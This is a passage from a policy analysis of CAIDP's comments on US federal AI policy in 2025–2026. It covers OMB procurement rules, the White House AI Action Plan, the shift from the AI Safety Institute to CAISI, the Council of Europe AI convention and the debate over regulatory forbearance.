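In December 2025, OMB added guidance on buying large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It implements a Trump order against what the administration calls "woke AI" and requires models to meet the "Unbiased AI Principles". Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* describes the terms. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy and documentation about the model, system or data, including training summaries. Users must have a way to report outputs that violate the principles. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency must be able to end the contract for default. Agencies are to add these terms to existing contracts where practicable. The guidance expires in December 2027.

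CAIDP had long argued for disclosure and enforceable consequences, and this guidance contains both. But the breach for which a vendor can lose its contract is failing to meet the administration's standard of neutrality. The guidance did not restore the duties on discrimination and individual notice that OMB had dropped in April.

The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts that many agencies share, proposed a wider clause in 2026. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Coalition Comment on Proposed GSAR 552.239 7001* (2026), it would cover all AI that a contractor uses to perform its work, including tools it never sells to the government. For example, a consulting firm that used a chatbot to draft a report for an agency would have to comply.

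The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges, according to the news digest *GAO Warns OMB On AI Privacy* (2026). It also found weak rules for auditing systems that handle sensitive data.

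## The White House AI Action Plan of 2025

CAIDP's next comment went to an administration that wanted fewer rules for AI developers. On February 6, 2025, OSTP asked the public what to include in the AI Action Plan that President Trump had ordered two weeks earlier. The plan was meant to strengthen American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from holding back private companies. OSTP had already concluded that President Biden's revoked order was one of those burdens, but it invited comments on almost any AI policy topic, including safety standards, regulation, government purchasing, the explainability of AI outputs and international cooperation.

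Each person or organization could file one response of up to 15 pages by March 15. Respondents also had to state that the government could reuse their text "without attribution." OSTP could therefore adopt an idea without crediting anyone, so a missing citation is even weaker evidence that a comment had no influence than it was in NTIA's inquiry.

NITRD's official archive, *Comments Received in Response to*, contains 10,068 responses. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, counted about 755 from organizations. Nearly all the individuals who responded were worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work.

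### CAIDP's ten points

Before the deadline, CAIDP published a page that listed ten recommendations and said it planned to comment. Its list of statements includes the comment, titled "Recommendations for National AI Plan" and dated March 15, but does not name the signatories. A Government Technology round-up, *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*, reports that CAIDP offered ten points and mentions public safety, algorithmic fairness and rights protections, all of which are on the earlier page. The comment probably followed that page closely, but its exact wording and any part Randolph played in it are unconfirmed.

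In two of its points, CAIDP wanted to ensure that neither the government nor private companies deploy AI systems that are dangerous or that violate privacy, civil liberties or civil rights. This was its most ambitious request, since stopping companies would probably require new legislation. The page does not specify who would decide that a system is dangerous, or what would happen to a company that deployed it anyway.

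CAIDP asked the government to fully fund the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that tested advanced models, and to lead international work on standards for safe deployment. On purchasing, it wanted the government to carry forward OMB's 2024 memorandum, with accountability, risk management and performance checks. It also wanted clear human responsibility for designing, developing, buying and using AI.

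CAIDP also said that experts and users should be able to understand how an AI system works and what it produces, and that good documentation should let them trace particular inputs and outputs. Under the heading "Algorithmic Fairness", CAIDP asked only for transparency, both in content moderation and in systems that affect Americans' lives. The remaining points called for AI that needs less energy and data, and for ratification of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

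The ten points are milder than CAIDP's 2023 comment to NTIA and leave out its demand for mandatory assessments, audits and certifications. The word "ensure" in the points implies some obligation, but CAIDP did not specify how to meet it.

### The appeal to Trump's first term

CAIDP advised other commenters to read Trump's executive orders on AI from 2019 and 2020. Three of the ten points on its own list closely follow Section 3 of the 2020 order, which set principles for federal agencies' use of AI. The order required agencies to make AI "sufficiently understandable by subject matter experts, users, and others", to assign human roles clearly, and to document systems so that people could trace the inputs and outputs.

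CAIDP asked for more than Trump's order had in two respects. It wrote of AI systems in general, while the order covered only federal agencies. It also left out the order's qualification that documentation was required only "as appropriate and to the extent practicable".

The rest of the list also suits its audience. CAIDP wrote of "American leadership", "the safety of Americans" and "American values", and did not mention the Universal Guidelines, the OECD principles or UNESCO, which it usually relies on. It may have mentioned content moderation to appeal to the same audience, as many conservatives had accused social media companies of suppressing their views.

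Other commenters also appealed to the administration's earlier principles. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) cited the 2019 and 2020 orders. The US Chamber of Commerce, according to Government Technology, quoted a first-term statement that AI should reflect human rights, the rule of law and the right to privacy. If the administration had returned to these principles, it would have been hard to credit CAIDP in particular.

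### What the administration adopted

The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text. The plan has no legal force of its own, as IAPP points out, but Trump signed three executive orders alongside it that bind agencies. They cover "woke AI" in government, data center permits and exports of American AI.

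The first recommendations are about removing rules. The administration told OMB to work with agencies to revise or repeal any that "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and to consider limiting some AI funding for states whose rules might make that funding less effective. It also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's Biden-era investigations to ensure they did not rely on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation." The review could make complaints to the commission less effective, including those like the one CAIDP filed about OpenAI in 2023.

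| CAIDP's request | Action Plan, July 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that needs less energy and data | More power and faster permits for data centers; research into new kinds of AI | Trump signed the order on permits in July 2025 |
| A fully funded AI Safety Institute and US leadership on safety standards | Evaluation and standards work for the institute's successor | Successor tests models under voluntary agreements; full funding unconfirmed |
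| Accountable purchasing and clear human responsibility | A shared purchasing system; contracts only for "objective" language models | OMB replaced its memorandum in April 2025 and added neutrality terms that December |
| No deployment of systems that are dangerous or violate rights | National security evaluations; no guardrails for high-risk uses, according to IAPP | More than 10 agencies had joined a security testing taskforce by May 2026 |
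| Understandable and traceable systems | Research on how models work and how to control them | NIST had outlined documentation standards by March 2026 |
| Transparency in content moderation and in systems that affect people | Purchasing rules against ideological bias; changes to NIST's risk framework | Revised framework still to come in March 2026 |
| Ratification of the Council of Europe convention | Support for international rules that promote innovation | US signed in 2024; ratification unconfirmed |

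The administration's position was closest to CAIDP's on understandable AI. It acknowledged that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" and that this makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposed a research program led by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. CAIDP wanted the systems people already use to be understandable. If nobody can explain why a program rejects some applications for benefits, research may eventually help, but people applying now still get no explanation.

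NIST's later work on documentation is more practical. In a March progress report, NIST (2026) described an outline for a standard on documenting datasets and models, which it planned to expand into a full draft and submit to standards organizations. Such a standard could make systems easier to trace, though following it would be voluntary.

The administration most clearly rejected CAIDP's recommendations on deployment. IAPP found that many organizations had, like CAIDP, asked for safeguards on high-risk uses, including some that shared the administration's enthusiasm for faster development. The plan contained no such safeguards and did not propose a federal privacy law.

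In the plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, but it did not address CAIDP's old objection that the framework was voluntary. The Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, praised the existing framework in its own comment and asked for "voluntary, harmonized, flexible" standards, according to Biometric Update's *Calls for national standards grow as US AI action plan takes shape*.

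### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On June 3, 2025, before the plan came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), still within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been justified in the name of national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute never had the power to regulate companies, so the change removed no binding rule.

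Lutnick kept much of the testing but narrowed its purpose. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It would also look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' AI. The list did not include discrimination and privacy, which were central to CAIDP's idea of safety. Abroad, CAISI would defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation," whereas CAIDP had wanted the United States to lead on standards for safe deployment.

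CAISI has nevertheless done substantial safety work. NIST reported that its agreements with leading AI companies gave it access to models before and after release and let its staff try to bypass their safeguards. CAISI also built a system that automatically searches for ways to hijack AI agents, and found that common security tests often overstate models' safety against attackers who adapt. It leads a growing government taskforce on national security testing, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

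This partly meets CAIDP's request for a strong public testing body. But Lutnick gave CAISI no authority to stop a release, so if it finds that a model is dangerous, it has to rely on the company to act. The plan also could not guarantee CAISI's budget, because Congress controls federal spending. IAPP noted in 2025 that the administration was giving NIST more work after cuts to its staff and budget.

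### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. Its AI convention requires countries that join to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It covers public bodies directly but gives countries more freedom in how they deal with private companies. Joining would therefore not necessarily have given the United States the strict rules for business that CAIDP wanted.

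CAIDP called the Council of Europe convention "US-sponsored", which overstates the US role. The United States is not a member of the Council and took part in the negotiations as an observer. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, but a signature alone does not make its obligations binding. If the President submitted it as a treaty, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it before he could ratify it. CAIDP has campaigned internationally for countries to sign and ratify the convention, but there is no confirmed US ratification.

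The administration's approach to international rules makes ratification of the convention unlikely. In the plan, the administration called for countering Chinese influence in bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD. In a passage that NIST quotes, it told American officials to "vigorously advocate for international AI governance approaches that promote innovation." The convention's human rights duties are not obviously incompatible with that aim, but the administration was cutting domestic rules and had little reason to take on new international obligations.

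### The case against mandatory safeguards

On September 26, 2025, OSTP (2025) followed up on the plan by asking which federal rules "unnecessarily hinder" AI, and it accepted comments until October 27. CAIDP's list includes no reply, but its newest entry is from October 4, so CAIDP may have responded later.

Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025) made one of the most detailed arguments against early regulation in this round, in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*. They recommend "strategic forbearance", which means enforcing existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while collecting evidence about what AI does. They argue that rules written now are likely to forbid useful products and miss real harms because nobody knows how the technology will develop. Compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, which have fewer sales to spread their legal bills over.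 Waiting also has value because a government that has not yet committed to a rule can write a better one later.

Fruits and colleagues use a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight as their model. Congress postponed most passenger safety rules for years, unless a serious accident occurred, but the Federal Aviation Administration still licensed launches and companies had to tell passengers about the risks. They credit this approach with helping the industry grow and giving regulators enough flight data to write better standards.

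The comparison is weaker for many of the systems that worry CAIDP. A space tourist can read the warnings and decide whether to fly, but a job applicant screened by software doesn't get that choice. The paper's main cost figure is also of limited use against CAIDP's proposals. It is an estimate that conflicting state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years, which mainly supports having a single national standard. CAIDP has wanted a federal AI law too, but in May 2025 it urged state attorneys general to oppose federal limits on state AI regulation. Under that approach, companies could have to follow both federal and state laws.

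Their example of General Motors is more persuasive. In January 2018 the company asked for an exemption from safety standards written for human drivers so it could deploy a self-driving car. Regulators took 15 months to ask for public comment, and the company withdrew the request in 2020 before they had decided. This is good evidence that old rules can block new products for no clear safety benefit, but it does not show that a duty to document or test an AI system would do the same.

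CAIDP's ten points do not answer this argument directly. The group's closest reply is older testimony to Congress by Merve Hickok, who said that the United States lacked "the laws that we need" to manage AI's consequences. EPIC, another privacy and civil liberties group, answered more fully in October 2025. It pointed out that the government has long regulated drugs, airlines and consumer products for safety, and criticized OSTP for asking which rules get in the way without asking which are missing. EPIC wanted OSTP to withdraw the inquiry. OSTP had itself acknowledged that AI's benefits could not come through "complete de-regulation."

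CAIDP's request for traceable systems may be its best response to those who would rely on existing law. A rejected applicant can already sue an employer for discrimination, but the case may be very hard to prove without records of how a hiring program scored the applicants. The same records would help regulators gather the evidence that Fruits and colleagues want them to wait for. Keeping the records would cost money, though, which would burden a small developer more than Google.
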